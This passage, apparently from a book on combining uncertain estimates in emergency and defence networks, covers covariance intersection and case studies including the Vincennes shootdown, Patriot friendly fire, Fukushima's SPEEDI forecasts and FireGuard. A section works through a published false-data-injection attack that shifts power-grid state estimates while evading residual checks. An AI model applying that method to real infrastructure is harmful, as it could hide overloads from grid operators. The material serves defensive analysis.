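Here ω is a number between 0 and 1, which the software usually chooses to make P as small as possible. For a position on a map, P is a matrix that describes the uncertainty in every direction, and the software minimises a single measure of its size. The formula differs from the usual rule only in the factors ω and 1 − ω. Because they add up to one, two sources can't produce more confidence than a single source by simply agreeing. For the freighter,

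1/P = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4 = 1/4

so P stays at 4 whatever ω is and however many times the estimate comes back.

Forsling and colleagues state that the variance from the formula never understates the actual error, however strongly the two sources are correlated, provided that neither source understated its own error. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can give a tighter bound for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation. A tighter bound may exist for three or more estimates.

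This safe method loses a lot of precision when the sources really are independent. If the navy had used its own radar, two estimates of variance 4 would have justified a variance of 2, but the formula still gives 4. If the variances are 1 and 4, the formula sets ω to 1 and keeps the better estimate, while ordinary fusion of independent sources would have reduced the variance to 0.8. For a single quantity, the method never improves on its best source. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's results pessimistic because the method treats all the data as totally correlated.

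Covariance intersection does better when the sources are accurate in different directions. Suppose one radar fixes the freighter's east-west position with a variance of 1 and its north-south position with a variance of 16, and a second radar has the opposite strengths. Covariance intersection gives a variance of about 1.9 in both directions. If the radars are independent, ordinary fusion gives about 0.94, so the cautious estimate has twice the variance, but it is still far more useful than either radar's estimate alone.

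A network that records what its members share can avoid some of this waste. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that members exchange only the difference between what they observed and what they predicted, because these differences are closer to independent than full estimates. It also recommends comparing the actual errors with the reported uncertainty over time. If the errors stay too large, the designers have overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a noisy sensor. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) proposes PACT, a method for robots that work alongside people, which gives the software an explicit statement of what counts as one unit of evidence. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024) describes combining estimates with no knowledge of their correlations as a mature subject, and combining them with partial knowledge as an active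 area of research.

The ordinary rule for combining estimates assumes that their errors are uncorrelated, which stops being true in an emergency network as soon as agencies relay each other's estimates. Covariance intersection instead assumes that every source reports its own variance accurately, and a jammed river gauge violates that assumption. Many intelligence reports have no variance for the formula to use. Tracing their provenance would be the obvious way to count them correctly, but the tearline, the version written for wider release, often omits it.

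### False readings that agree with each other

A returned copy makes an estimate look too certain, but coordinated false readings can move the estimate as far as an attacker likes. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 how this could happen in an electricity grid, where a control centre collects readings from hundreds of meters and calculates the condition of the whole network from them. Engineers call this state estimation. The longer version of their work, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, starts from a standard linear model:

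z = Hx + e

The meter readings are z, and their errors are e. The operators want to know x, a set of quantities such as the phase angle of the voltage at each point in the grid. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine the matrix H, which gives the reading each meter should show for any given x.

The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the real readings, z, then calculates the readings that x̂ would produce, Hx̂. The gap between the two sets of readings, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is the residual. If it exceeds a set limit, at least one meter probably disagrees with the others. The software commonly then discards the reading that fits worst and calculates again.

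The attack adds false amounts a to the readings, chosen so that a = Hc for some c. These are exactly the changes in the readings that a real change of c in the grid would cause. The best fit therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new gap is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is unchanged, so if the original readings pass the check, the false ones pass too. The attacker can make c as large as they like.

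For example, three meters measure the power flow on one line. Since all three should show the same flow, H is a column of three ones. The meters read 100, 101 and 99 megawatts, and the software raises an alarm if the residual is above 2.5. The attacker wants the software to overstate the flow by 30 megawatts.

| Meters raised by 30 MW | Readings | Estimate | Residual | What the check does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
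| None | 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 1.4 | Accepts the readings |
| One | 130, 101, 99 | 110 | 24.5 | Raises an alarm, discards the false reading and returns to 100 |
| Two | 130, 131, 99 | 120 | 25.7 | Raises an alarm, discards the honest reading and settles on 130.5 |
| All three | 130, 131, 129 | 130 | 1.4 | Accepts the readings |

If two meters give false readings, the alarm goes off and the automatic repair makes things worse. Liu and colleagues note that power engineers already knew about this problem and had developed better ways to identify several related bad readings. But those methods also start only when there is a large residual, so an attack on all three meters defeats them too. Subtracting 30 megawatts instead of adding it would hide an overload in the same way.

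In a real grid the attacker doesn't have to control every meter, because each unknown quantity affects only the meters near it. In a simulation of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that controlling 10 meters was enough in most cases to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. They also proved that in a grid with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable attack. In the three-meter example m − n is 2, so the attacker needs all three.

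The attack is still hard to carry out. The attacker must know the current layout of the grid, which companies guard and which often changes because of maintenance and breakdowns. They must also tamper with meters behind fences or with the data on its way to the control centre. The linear model becomes inaccurate on large grids, which may limit the attack's effect. Experienced operators may also notice that something is wrong, according to the paper. One well-protected meter would spoil the attack on the three-meter line, but only if the software did not discard its reading when the other two differed from it.

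Here the assumption that bad readings disagree with good ones fails. It can fail without an attacker, as it does when river gauges share a faulty benchmark. The equation also assumes that H is right, but a storm that brings down power lines changes H. If the operators' version is out of date, readings from working meters can look inconsistent, and the software may discard them. If an attacker's version is out of date, their false readings may no longer be consistent with each other.

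### How many attacked sensors a network can withstand

Outvoting the false meters works in the table when there is one of them and fails when there are two. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014), in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, give the exact limit for a much larger class of systems, including ones that change over time. Their model is

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

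y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The state x might contain a ship's position and speed, or the water levels along a river. The matrix A describes how x changes from one moment to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The attacker controls up to q of the p sensors and can add any false amount e to their readings. A control centre tries to work out the starting state from T rounds of readings, without knowing which sensors the attacker controls.

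It can always succeed if and only if the following condition holds. For every non-zero difference d between two possible starting states, more than 2q sensors must show a non-zero value in at least one of

Cd, CAd, CA²d, …, CAᵀ⁻¹d

where the last exponent is T − 1. In plain terms, any two different situations must look different on more than 2q sensors at some point during the T rounds.

This is true for much the same reason that the police could not tell which of their partners was faulty. Suppose only 2q sensors give different readings in a flood than in normal conditions. On the day of a flood, an attacker who controls half of those sensors makes them show normal conditions. On an ordinary day, an attacker who controls the other half makes them show a flood. The centre receives identical readings on both days, so it cannot calculate which day it is.

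Since at most p sensors can show a difference, the condition requires 2q to be less than p. Exact recovery is therefore impossible once an attacker controls at least half of the sensors. For almost all choices of A and C, the largest number of attacked sensors that a network can withstand is p/2 − 1, rounded up to a whole number. This means one out of three or four, two out of five and four out of ten. Three sensors can withstand an attack on one of them, while three agencies can't cope with one faulty member, because each sensor sends one reading to one centre and so can't give different answers to different recipients.

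The share of attacked sensors can be a misleading measure, though. On a river with eight gauges upstream and two downstream, a change upstream eventually shows on all ten, but a change downstream shows only on the two there. The condition then requires 2 to be greater than 2q, which is false even for q = 1. An attacker who controls one downstream gauge, a tenth of the network, can make the level at the town impossible to determine, no matter how many gauges are added upstream.

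Repeated measurements can make up for some missing sensors if the state changes in a known way. Five radars that measure only a ship's position each reveal its speed too after two rounds, because two ships that start at the same point with different speeds will be in different places by the second round.

Emergencies undermine several of these assumptions at once. When a dam fails, the river no longer follows the A that the engineers measured. The model also leaves out ordinary measurement noise, which real sensors always have. Later methods that include noise can't recover the state exactly, but they can keep the error within a bound while fewer than half of the sensors are compromised. The proof also assumes that the set of attacked sensors is fixed, but an attacker may move from one station to another during a war. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still assumes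 that the set doesn't change and that the defenders know its maximum size.

The maximum size may be the hardest assumption to justify. If all the gauges are the same model with the same software flaw, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into all of them, so the number of gauges is a poor measure of the network's safety.

Some recent work drops the fixed limit on the number of attacked sensors or looks for other ways to reduce their influence. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes an attacker who controls some fraction of the sensors. A dishonest sensor usually has access to its own observations but not to the other sensors' reports, so the attacker must choose a false report without knowing what the honest sensors will report. *Tight Convergence Rates for Online Distributed Linear Estimation with Adversarial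 Measurements* (2026) establishes how quickly an estimate computed across many computers approaches the right answer despite false measurements. Speed matters because an officer who has to order an evacuation cannot use an estimate that becomes accurate only after the deadline.

Another approach is to learn which sources are reliable. In *Source Reliability Weighted Observer Design for Open Client Server Networks* (2026), an estimator that weighted its sources by their reliability eventually tracked the true state, while one that used every source stayed biased. The misleading sources in that work don't plan their deception. An adversary could send accurate reports for months to earn a high weight, then send false ones when a war begins.

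## Shared aircraft tracks and mistaken shootdowns, from 1988

The methods in the last section depend on knowing which object each reading describes, and air-defence crews often can't be sure of that. In July 1988 the US cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had tracked the airliner accurately since take-off and showed it climbing, but several of the crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

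### How ships share and renumber a track

Ships and aircraft in a naval force exchange tracks over a data link, a radio network that connects their computers. The Vincennes used one called Link 11. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes how it worked. When a radar picked up an aircraft, the ship's system gave it a four-digit track number and sent the number and the aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude to the rest of the link. Each ship took its numbers from its own block so no two ships would use the same one. The Vincennes had 4400 to 4576, and the frigate USS Sides had 3400 to 3576.

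Two ships often detect the same aircraft at about the same moment, and each gives it a number. The software then has to determine whether the two tracks describe one aircraft, and it can use the same kind of test used for the two river gauges. If it wrongly merges the tracks of two aircraft, one of them is hidden. If it fails to merge two tracks of the same aircraft, that aircraft appears on the screen twice, perhaps once as friendly and once as unknown. Both mistakes are more likely if a ship's estimate of its own position is wrong, because every track it sends is then displaced.

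Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, automatically merged matching tracks, keeping one track number and releasing the other for reuse without alerting the operators. The computer also kept a permanent identifier for each aircraft, but the operators couldn't see it. They could call up an aircraft's details either by selecting its symbol with a trackball or by typing its track number. Selecting the symbol always brought up the aircraft at that point on the screen, but typing a number brought up whichever aircraft currently held it, which could be a different one if the number had been reused.

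### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The main record of the shootdown is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). A team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compiled it from the ship's data tapes and testimony from its crew and the crews of two nearby ships.

On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. At 0647 GMT its radar picked up an aircraft 47 nautical miles away, just after take-off from Bandar Abbas, which was both a civil airport and a fighter base. Crews in the area were under orders to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the crew needed evidence to clear the airliner.

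They soon had false evidence that the airliner was a military aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Both airliners and military aircraft reply in a format called Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner replied only in Mode III, with the code 6760, but the sailor responsible for identification briefly saw a Mode II code, 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

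The investigators think the operator was seeing another aircraft's reply. His device accepted replies only from a chosen range of distances, which he had set when the airliner was near the airfield. The range didn't move with the airliner, and he left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have replied to his device's signal. The code was probably genuine, but he attached it to the wrong aircraft.

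He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuits, and another operator added the label "F-14" to the symbol on the large screen. Within about a minute, the ship had reported an F-14 to the task force commander and to an aircraft carrier. One officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to show that he had heard.

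The crew also broadcast warnings, but the airliner did not reply. The investigators believed its pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to the emergency frequency. They also found that the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05, about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later.

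The table compares altitudes from the ship's tapes with those that crew members later recalled.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the ship's tapes | Altitude that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 22 | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft, 7,800 ft and 7,700 ft |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft and 7,800 ft |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft, at 6 miles |

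The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles to the east, also saw it climbing. The crew of the Vincennes had the correct altitudes too. Their radio warnings put the aircraft at 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which matches the tapes. They sent the last of these warnings less than two and a half minutes before the captain fired.

The investigators judged that the altitudes reached the captain, Rogers, correctly until about 0653:45, when the airliner was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, who managed the air tracks, said he then reported that the airliner was descending. An officer with the same data on his console passed this on without checking. He testified that he knew the men who made the reports and had no reason to doubt them. Rogers was watching the gunboats on his own display, and the large screens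 couldn't show altitude.

Senior officers disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude had decided the matter. He argued that the crew would have treated the aircraft the same way without the F-14 label, because it would still have been an approaching "assumed hostile" that did not answer. If he was right, the order to presume hostility did more harm than any single bad reading. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer system.

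The false account also reached the public. A report from the ship later that day described the aircraft as an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, compares Crowe's first statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was outside its normal air corridor, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The airliner was inside the corridor and climbing, and it was higher and slower than he had said.

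### Whether a reused track number misled the crew

The tapes do not show why experienced operators reported a descent. Navy doctors told the investigators that the coordinator, already convinced that he was tracking an F-14, may have unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit an attack. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also thought he might have called out only the range, which was falling, and that others took the numbers for altitude. Or he may have misread his display and swapped range and altitude.

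Rogers later gave a different explanation, which Dotterway takes up using interviews with him and the investigation's data. It depends on the number 4474, and the Navy's own log contains much of the sequence:

1. At 0647 the Vincennes gave the airliner the number 4474.
2. At 0648 the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis correctly merged the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474.
3. At 0651 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link. It was using 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the south-east.
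4. At 0652 someone at a fire-control console on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds. The data showed an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.
5. Forty seconds later 4474 disappeared from the system.

According to Rogers, the other aircraft was a US A-6 attack jet, to which a destroyer had happened to give the same number. Rogers said that when the airliner was about 20 miles away he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An unidentified operator typed in the old number and read out the A-6's data, 459 knots and descending from 12,000 feet. On this account, everyone read the display correctly, and the error was the old number in Rogers's question.

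The investigators had ruled out a "track crossover", by which they meant that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This does not refute Rogers, whose account concerns two aircraft that used 4474 one after the other.

The best evidence that the crew saw data from two aircraft is the speeds they recalled. Two crew members remembered the aircraft flying at 445 and 450 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots, while the A-6 was flying at 448. Dotterway also divided 18 recollections of altitude into those close to the tapes and those far from them. One group fit a climbing aircraft and the other a descending one, and she takes this as another sign that the crew had seen data from two aircraft.

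That sorting is weak evidence, though. The airliner was climbing, so recollections chosen because they match the tapes will also show a climb. Anything that made memories less accurate towards the end could make the rest appear to show a descent. For example, the investigators found that a recollection of 7,800 feet at 6 miles matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling. Other crew members recalled the same altitude from moments before the launch. The ship's report that day contained both 7,800 feet and 445 knots, so some witnesses may have been remembering the report, although that does not explain where its writer got the speed.

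The timing also raises doubts about Rogers's explanation. If the investigators were right that the captain received correct altitudes until about 0653:45, the A-6's data had left the system before the false reports began. But several witnesses put the first talk of a descent earlier, when the aircraft was around 20 miles away, which is when Rogers says he asked about 4474. The tapes show that the number changed and that someone called up the wrong aircraft, but not that anyone read its data aloud or that the captain acted on it. Rogers also had an obvious interest in an explanation that put more of the blame on the system.

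Whichever explanation is right, the design made the mistake easy. Either a message saying "4474 is now 4131" or a rule that crews never reuse a number during an engagement would have prevented the mistake Rogers describes. The investigators recommended that the Navy consider an option to show altitude on the large screen and look for a way to make the IFF device follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Navy would also give Aegis operators psychological tests, and that nobody would face discipline.

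### Patriot batteries in 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misidentified the aircraft even though the ship's computer had tracked it correctly. During the invasion of Iraq fifteen years later, the software in the US Army's Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft, and the crews had little information to check it against.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed how Patriot performed. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, and they fired at all nine that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But the batteries also fired at two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three aircrew, after the system classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. One aircraft was American and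 the other British, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar.

The board blamed three weaknesses. The military IFF system, Mode IV, performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The links between air-defence systems were also poor. Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft lacked the communications and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, although planners tended to assume that they routinely shared and matched their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", and even the connection to its closest contact, its battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak. Finally, Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the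 software.

That automatic mode suited a heavy missile attack, in which most fast objects would be hostile. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while the batteries engaged nine missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, an error rate that looks tiny in a factory test can be far too high in use. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, to use an invented figure, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. About 60 batteries were watching, so each flight also gave the system many chances to make a mistake.

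A Royal Air Force board of inquiry examined the British loss, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The software's classification rules were broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world rather than those Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF was not working, probably because of a power fault. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the battery relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider air picture.

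The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because the battery appeared to be its target.

### Slow objects that NORAD's radars had filtered out

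Patriot's software misclassified aircraft it had detected, but software can also remove an object before any operator can identify it. NORAD had set its radar processing to discard slow-moving returns so that birds and weather would not clutter the screens. That setting suited a time when the threats were bombers and cruise missiles, but it could also discard returns from balloons, which move slowly.

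On 4 February 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed North America. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, acknowledged that his command had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons. NORAD then changed its speed filters to let through slower and smaller objects, and operators began to see more of them. On 10, 11 and 12 February, US fighters shot down three unidentified objects, off northern Alaska, over Canada's Yukon territory and over Lake Huron.

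President Biden said on 16 February that the three were most likely balloons belonging to companies, researchers or hobbyists. He also said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky, and that the improved radar settings partly explained the new sightings. An officer who did not know about the new settings could easily have mistaken three objects in three days for a campaign. A shared air picture should therefore include the date and effect of any filter change, just as a river authority would tell its partners when it moves a gauge.

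Under the old filter setting, the screen looked the same when a balloon was flying as when the sky was empty. Loosening the filter fixed that error but also showed many more harmless objects that the radars could detect but not identify. Unlike the Patriot crew, commanders had hours to send pilots for a closer look, but the pilots couldn't identify the objects either.

### Better links as a remedy

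The inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns largely favoured sharing more tracks. The Defense Science Board wanted air-defence systems to share more so that a battery would know what other radars had already identified. The British inquiry treated the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado as a contributing factor. If an airborne radar has followed an aircraft since it took off from a friendly base, the aircraft is clearly not a missile, and a data link can deliver that history faster than a voice call.

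While a coordinator on the USS Vincennes was reporting that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending, the ship was sending accurate, rising altitudes to everyone on Link 11. The task force commander, who agreed to the engagement, had no usable real-time link, so he could not check what the Vincennes told him. On the USS Sides, two crew members judged the aircraft to be an Iranian Haj flight, carrying pilgrims to Mecca, but their tactical officer did not recall hearing them say so. The captain of the Sides also saw it climbing past 11,000 feet and decided that it was no threat to his ship, but Link 11 did not carry his judgment or the crew members'.

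A data link can't correct an error that all its users accept. The Vincennes told the carrier Forrestal that track 4131 was an F-14, and the carrier replied that it held the track. The reply confirmed that both ships had a symbol in the same place but added no evidence about the type of aircraft. The carrier's own radar plane never detected the airliner. To prevent such false agreement, each track needs a record that includes which sensor detected the aircraft, who identified it and on what grounds.

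Even with modern data links, a crew may not use the information it receives. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet came from the carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was protecting. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy published its investigation a year later and found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to him. He had lost track of the situation, and his team did not help him understand it again. The investigators also blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group.

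In addition to data links, the Defense Science Board called for protected corridors for returning aircraft, a repaired IFF system, and new software, displays and training that would give operators more control over a battery's main actions. The corridors still work when a battery has lost its link and an aircraft's transponder has failed, as long as the pilot stays inside them and the battery's crew knows where they are.

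## Civil disasters, from 2005: forecasts and alerts with missing or wrong inputs

Hurricane Katrina reached the US Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. Shortly after eight that morning, the National Weather Service warned that a levee on New Orleans' Industrial Canal had broken. By evening much of the city was filling with water, but the Homeland Security Operations Center, whose job was to keep the White House informed, said preliminary reports indicated that the levees had held.

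A Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), examined the mistake. The centre's director had conflicting reports and wanted confirmation before he passed on bad news. He testified that television pictures of people drinking in the French Quarter had reassured him. The pictures were genuine, but the French Quarter stands on some of the highest ground in the city. An official of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had seen a large breach from a helicopter that afternoon and telephoned the agency's director, but his account did not correct the mistake in Washington that evening.

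The storm had also cut more than three million telephone lines, so the fewest reports often came from the places with the worst damage. Rumours took the place of some of the missing reports. A team brought a refrigerated truck to the Superdome, the stadium where thousands had taken shelter, to collect a reported 200 bodies, but found six.

A White House review in February 2006 blamed the lack of a common operational picture for much of the poor coordination. That October, Congress made a new National Operations Center responsible for providing such a picture to the federal government and, where appropriate, to states and cities. The Department of Homeland Security already had a web network for sharing information, but its inspector general found that many users had no clear guidance on it and kept using the telephone. President Bush also ordered a national public warning system. FEMA built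 a gateway for it, which authorities have used since 2012 to send alerts to every compatible mobile phone in a chosen area.

### Fire outlines from classified satellites

Military satellites can detect the heat of a wildfire, but their images are generally classified. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Department and intelligence agencies worked for a year to declassify the imagery needed for FireGuard, a National Guard programme that maps wildfires for civil agencies. The programme began as a pilot project in California in 2018 or 2019, depending on the account.

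According to Schultz's *Inside FireGuard* (2025), an article from the company whose mapping software carries the results, algorithms merge data from military sensors and civilian weather satellites, and analysts then remove false detections, such as hot rocks and industrial heat. The National Guard Bureau's *FireGuard Program Enhances National Guard Wildfire-fighting* (2022) states that FireGuard uses the same algorithm as Firefly, a detection system run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but filters the output more heavily and "sanitizes" it into unclassified products. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite images of wildfires are saving lives* (2021) adds that officials alter the images to hide what the satellites can do.

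Fire crews receive an outline of the fire on a map, which FireGuard can update every ten minutes. A FireGuard officer says in CBS News' *Colorado National Guard members support response efforts at wildfires* that an aircraft or drone typically maps a fire's edge at most three times a day.

*FireGuard Polygons (YTD)*, a description on IFTDSS, the federal planning site for fire managers, warns that the outlines are not accurate enough for mapping and that nobody should use them to assign crews. A crew that finds the fire several hundred metres outside its outline can't easily tell whether the sensor was imprecise, the fire has moved or the military blurred the image. Each explanation calls for a different correction, and the information needed to identify the right one is on the classified side of the cross-domain guard.

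During the Marshall Fire in Colorado in December 2021, high winds kept aircraft on the ground. FireGuard supplied the only maps available for the first eight hours, which helped officials evacuate about 35,000 people, according to the Air National Guard. A rough outline is good enough to decide which suburbs to evacuate, but a crew choosing an escape route needs a more accurate outline. These accounts of success come mostly from the programme's own officers and partners. A 2025 U.S. House bill would require a yearly comparison of FireGuard's first maps with the final edges of the fires. This would begin an independent error record if it separated mistakes in the first maps from later growth of the fires.

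The supply of data also depends on defence officials. FireGuard's access to the satellites was due to expire at the end of September 2021, in the middle of the fire season, even though California's fire agency was using the product every hour that summer. The programme survived, and Congress later gave it a basis in law. But under the text in PolicyRisk's *Title 32, §510*, the defence secretary "may" run the programme and is not required to. The House bill would make it mandatory by changing "may" to "shall".

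### Fukushima: a radiation forecast without reactor data

Japan had spent more than 10 billion yen on the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI), which was designed to predict where radiation from a nuclear accident would go. It needed weather forecasts, a terrain map and an estimate of what was escaping from the reactor. A separate computer system was supposed to calculate the release estimate from instrument readings at the plant.

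On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the reactor data stopped arriving. Within about two hours the science ministry ordered SPEEDI into emergency mode. With no measured release, its operators assumed that the plant was emitting one becquerel an hour, a negligible amount, and calculated each hour where it would spread. They could later multiply the results by the true release if it became known.

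The arithmetic shows what such a map can and can't do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wind blows towards a southern town in the morning and a north-western town in the afternoon. Each unit of radioactive material gives the town downwind a dose of 2. Then

southern dose = 2 × morning release

north-western dose = 2 × afternoon release

A map that assumes one unit in each period gives both towns a dose of 2. If the reactor releases 10 units in the morning and 1 in the afternoon, the southern town gets 20 and the north-western town gets 2. If the larger release comes in the afternoon, the doses are reversed. The map correctly shows the wind's direction in each period, but it can't show which town will get the larger dose without the missing reactor data.

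The government drew its evacuation zones as circles instead, with a radius of 3 km on the first evening and 20 km a day later. Thousands of people from the town of Namie went north-west to its Tsushima district, about 30 km from the plant. On 15 March the wind shifted from blowing south to blowing north-west, and that evening rain and snow brought down the heaviest fallout on land in a band that covered Tsushima. Namie moved its people again the same day, so a family's exposure depended partly on the hour it left. Some residents of other towns also drove into the band.

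Several agencies already had SPEEDI's maps. Early on 12 March, the nuclear regulator had sent two results to Prime Minister Naoto Kan's office with a note that they were unreliable, and officials there did not show them to Kan. The Fukushima prefectural government received 86 e-mails with forecasts and deleted 65 of them. On 14 March the science ministry began passing results to the US military through the foreign ministry, as a science ministry official told a parliamentary inquiry the following January. The Japanese public first saw a SPEEDI map on 23 March.

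Experts had made that first map by taking air samples around the plant and working backwards from the readings to the size of the release. To use invented figures again, if one unit of release should produce a reading of 0.001 at a sampling point and the team measures 5, the plant must have released about 5,000 units. The map showed that an infant who had stayed outdoors since the accident could have received a thyroid dose above 100 millisieverts, even in some places more than 30 km from the plant. The government published most of the hourly forecasts only in late April and May.

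Two official inquiries disagreed about how useful these forecasts could have been. The government's investigation committee, chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, reported in December 2011 and July 2012. It concluded that even the maps based on an assumed release would have helped towns and residents choose a better direction and time to leave. It also found that no agency had regarded publishing them as its job. The parliament's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, considered the maps too uncertain to base the first evacuation orders on. It believed the reconstruction of 23 March had misled people into thinking that an equally good forecast had been available from the start.

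The two inquiries were partly answering different questions. Officials deciding how far to evacuate need to know how much radiation is coming, which the maps could not show. People who must leave anyway and can choose between several roads mainly need to know which way the wind will blow while they travel. A map based on an assumed release is good enough for that, as long as the weather forecast is right and somebody sends an update when the wind changes. Without the update, people following a map from the morning of 15 March could have travelled towards the afternoon's fallout.

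The science ministry did use the forecasts on 15 March to choose where to send a measuring team, which recorded 330 microsieverts an hour about 20 km north-west of the plant. Anyone who stayed outdoors there for three hours would have received about one millisievert, Japan's normal annual limit for a member of the public. This seems to me the strongest point in the forecasts' favour, because they showed where a measurement was most needed even though they were too uncertain to set an evacuation zone.

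Measurements did not reach the public quickly either. US aircraft surveyed the area from 17 to 19 March and found the north-western band. The Japanese regulator and the science ministry received the results but did not pass them to the prime minister's office.

In October 2014 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority decided to stop using SPEEDI for evacuation decisions. Officials now order the first evacuations based on the state of the reactor, and later ones based on measured radiation. In 2016 the government let prefectures that still wanted forecasts use them on their own responsibility. The authority continued to object that nobody can predict the time and size of a release well enough.

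### The military weather data that hurricane forecasters nearly lost

In June 2025 an administrative decision in the US military nearly cut off data to hurricane forecasters, as the disaster itself had done to forecasters at Fukushima. The Space Force operates the three working satellites of the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP). A Navy centre processes their data and passes it to NOAA, the civil agency that includes the National Weather Service. In *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025), NOAA told users that the Navy centre would permanently stop doing this by 30 June, when the Atlantic hurricane season, which began on 1 June, would already be under way.

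NOAA cited a significant cybersecurity risk as the reason, while the Navy said the programme did not meet its IT modernisation requirements, according to Radio Canada International's *U.S. to keep sharing satellite data, relief for sea ice researchers*.

The DMSP satellites carry microwave sensors that can detect the structure beneath a hurricane's cloud tops. Ordinary satellite images often miss this structure, especially at night. Local 10's *Critical hurricane forecast tool abruptly terminated* (2025) estimates that DMSP supplied roughly half of the microwave scans available to forecasters. James Franklin, a retired branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, warned in the article that on some mornings forecasters would discover from the first daylight images that a storm had strengthened overnight.

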